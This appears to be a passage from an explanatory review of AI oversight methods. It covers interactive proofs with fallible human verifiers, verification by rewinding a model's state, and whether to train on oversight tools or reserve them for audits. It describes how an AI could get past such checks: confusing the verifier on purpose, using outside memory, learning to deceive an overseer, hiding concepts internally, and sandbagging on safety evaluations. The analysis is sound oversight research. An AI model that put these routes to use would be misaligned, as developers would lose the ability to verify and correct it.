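This condition is demanding because the developers need to know which features matter, which ones each output actually has, and what the evaluator believed about it. Lang and Forré relax the condition a little by proving that a broader model is enough if it can represent everything the true model can and adds no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building it from the internal activity of a capable language model. To imitate the evaluator's beliefs, developers might prompt the language model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier version of it that has similar blind spots. They call this the most speculative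 part of their proposal and have not tested it. A model that can imitate what people say may not represent their beliefs internally, and recovering values for superhuman work would require a model that understood the work.

### Deliberation as an interactive proof

Another approach is to design a check that stays reliable however the AI behaves. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful, untrusted prover and then accepts or rejects its claim. Zhang and colleagues adapt interactive proofs to a human verifier who can make mistakes. Their main example is an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts.

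Their protocol starts with an evidence score of 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/q̄, where

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

Here q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and c is the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly. The person accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, and rejects it if a check fails or the allotted rounds run out. If these values of q and c are right, the protocol accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the AI says.

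Such a guarantee would be valuable in training because, with δ set to 5%, no false claim could be accepted more than 5% of the time on average. An AI rewarded for acceptance would then have little to gain from making a falsehood more persuasive. By contrast, the polished answers in the first example were accepted every time.

The guarantee depends on the values of q and c. In the schedule example, q comes from the random draw, which the AI cannot influence. But c depends on the person, and an AI could cause mistakes by presenting accurate records in a confusing way. Zhang and colleagues therefore require c to hold after every possible exchange, which an average success rate cannot establish. For example, students in the APEL study answered correctly 72% of the time, but that does not show how often they would be right on the most confusing database an AI could devise.

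The protocol can also require very many checks. Suppose a schedule has 100 requirements and the organiser carries out each check correctly at least 90% of the time. Reducing δ to 5% then takes 332 passed checks, far more than the 20 rounds that Zhang and colleagues allow in this example. Unless every response is adequate and the organiser carries out every check correctly, the protocol doesn't guarantee that a true claim will be accepted. Even with an honest AI, the chance of 332 correct checks in a row could be practically zero. If the organiser were right 99.9% of the time, 299 checks would be enough, and a good schedule would pass at least 74% of the time.

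The method works better with Freivalds' test, which checks the product of two large grids of numbers. Zhang and colleagues compare five of its quick random checks with redoing the whole multiplication by hand. They assume a person would do the full multiplication correctly 94% of the time, which leaves a 6.2% chance of accepting a wrong product, compared with 3.3% for the quick checks. But these reliability figures are assumptions, and the full multiplication would also meet the 5% target if it were somewhat less demanding.

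Non-experts can meet some of the conditions. For example, they can compare two times in a schedule if someone gives them a complete list of requirements, along with records that the AI cannot alter. Nobody has measured whether they do this reliably enough. Zhang and colleagues also exclude claims about how a program behaves on every input, so the guarantee does not cover most software.

One study tested the general idea of questioning an AI, but with a language model as the verifier and without the prescribed checks. The results varied a lot. On GPQA's science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers without a change, and 15% of the wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. So a verifier that asks whatever questions seem sensible can approve wrong answers at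 a higher rate than correct ones.

### Checking with rewinding

An AI being questioned can normally adjust its later answers to fit the earlier questions. Developers who run the AI themselves can avoid this by saving its state and restoring it. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this to design a proof that does not assume any AI is honest, whereas debate relies on one of two AI systems arguing for the truth.

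Suppose an AI claims that fewer than 30% of an airline's 100,000 reviews mention legroom, but the true figure is 40%. To support the claim, it has to give an answer for each review, and more than 10,000 of those answers must be wrong. A person who checks 29 random reviews has a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

This works only if the AI settles all its answers before it is told which reviews the person will check. The verifier, a computer program in this method, therefore saves the AI's state once the answers are fixed and restores it before each question, so no answer can depend on the other questions. The AI also encodes a record of the whole calculation, and the verifier checks parts of this record to make sure the final result follows from the individual answers.

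Guan and colleagues treat human judgement as an "oracle", a source that the verifier can consult but not look inside. Their guarantee has three main conditions:

- The result must be robust, which means that it stays the same even if a certain share of the oracle's answers change. The legroom count is robust in this sense, but the claim that a schedule has no conflicts is not, because one conflict makes it false.
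- The verifier must be able to restore the AI completely, including any source of randomness.
- The AI must have no outside memory, such as a file in which it could record earlier questions.

If these conditions hold, an honest AI can always prove a correct result, while a dishonest one can get a wrong result accepted at most a third of the time. Repeating the procedure 26 times reduces that chance to less than one in a trillion. The number of human judgements depends on how robust the result is, not on the size of the calculation.

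In an experiment with handwritten digits, a simple image classifier replaced human judgement. It guessed each digit from six visible pixels, and the calculation was a majority vote over up to 67 million guesses. The verifier needed a median of about 76 guesses. At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth as long as doing the calculation directly, but the prover took about 60 times as long. The verifier saved time only above about seven million guesses, and these times exclude a one-time preparation step. The method could still be worthwhile when human judgement is expensive and computing is cheap.

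The part left to people suits non-experts well because they only answer a few easy questions while software handles the mathematics. However, the proof assumes that each question has one fixed answer. If a person disagreed with an honest AI on 2% of the reviews, a correct result would pass all 29 checks only 56% of the time. The proof also assumes that the person's judgement is correct, so it does not protect against mistakes that people make consistently.

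The other conditions depend on who runs the AI. A developer can save and restore a model during training, but a commercial chatbot's user cannot. An AI agent that can write files or post to a website has memory outside the model, unless the developer also restores the files and the website.

### Whether to train on oversight tools or keep them for audits

Neither kind of proof covers most of what developers want to know about a model, such as whether it flatters users or hides its mistakes. For these questions, developers use AI judges and investigators, whose findings are not guaranteed to be correct. Steinhardt argued in an essay for training specialised AI assistants to oversee other AI systems. Readers asked whether developers should train models on the assistants' findings or use the assistants only for audits.

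An alignment audit is an investigation of whether a model has harmful objectives that its ordinary behaviour does not reveal. To test how well audits work, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and had four teams of researchers investigate it without telling them what the objective was.

One commenter, who liked Steinhardt's plan, worried that a model trained against these tools could, as it became more capable, learn to deceive even an overseer that judges its work better than any human. If developers used the overseer only for audits, the model would learn less about it and would probably find it harder to fool. But an overseer that developers can never use in training is less useful, because it finds problems without helping to remove them.

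The commenter thought the answer might depend on the tool. Training a model to avoid unwanted concepts in its internal activity seemed a bad idea, presumably because the model could learn to hide the concepts and keep the behaviour. Training against behaviour an investigator had found might be acceptable. Developers could also use Docent, Transluce's tool for searching records of AI agents, to find and fix faulty training tasks, which removes a cause of bad behaviour without rewarding the model for satisfying Docent.

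Steinhardt agreed with most of this but compared reward-based training to electroshock therapy and questioned whether it should remain the main way to align models. Steinhardt hoped that a better understanding of how training data shapes behaviour would lead to gentler methods. Steinhardt also argued that a sufficiently capable overseer could catch deception. The overseer could be much smaller than the model it watches, and so less likely to develop strange goals of its own. That would make it easier to trust, but a model trained against it for long enough might still find its blind spots.

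The case for reserving at least some tools for the final audit seems stronger, because an audit is informative only if the model has not already adapted to it. Developers could still train on the others. But even a reserved tool loses value if developers keep changing the model until it passes. If an audit misses a bad model 10% of the time and developers test ten bad versions, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pass, assuming the misses are independent.

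The overseer's own training raises the same problem. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* proposes training an overseer to predict the results of experiments, in which programs change a model's inputs, training or internal activity and measure the effect. The plan is to use about 100,000 programs, each with around 10,000 different inputs. Transluce argues that this training data can never be wrong because the computer runs every experiment.

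A program that tests a model may not measure what its name suggests. One of Transluce's examples checks for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test. It gives a model the same tasks with and without a label that says "safety eval", has a second language model rate the answers from 0 to 10, and reports sandbagging if the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the label. Even a real drop may reflect a more cautious style that the second model rates lower. Transluce wants people to run the code and examine the results themselves. A non-expert could compare a few pairs of answers, but would need help to tell whether the Python program had set up a fair test.
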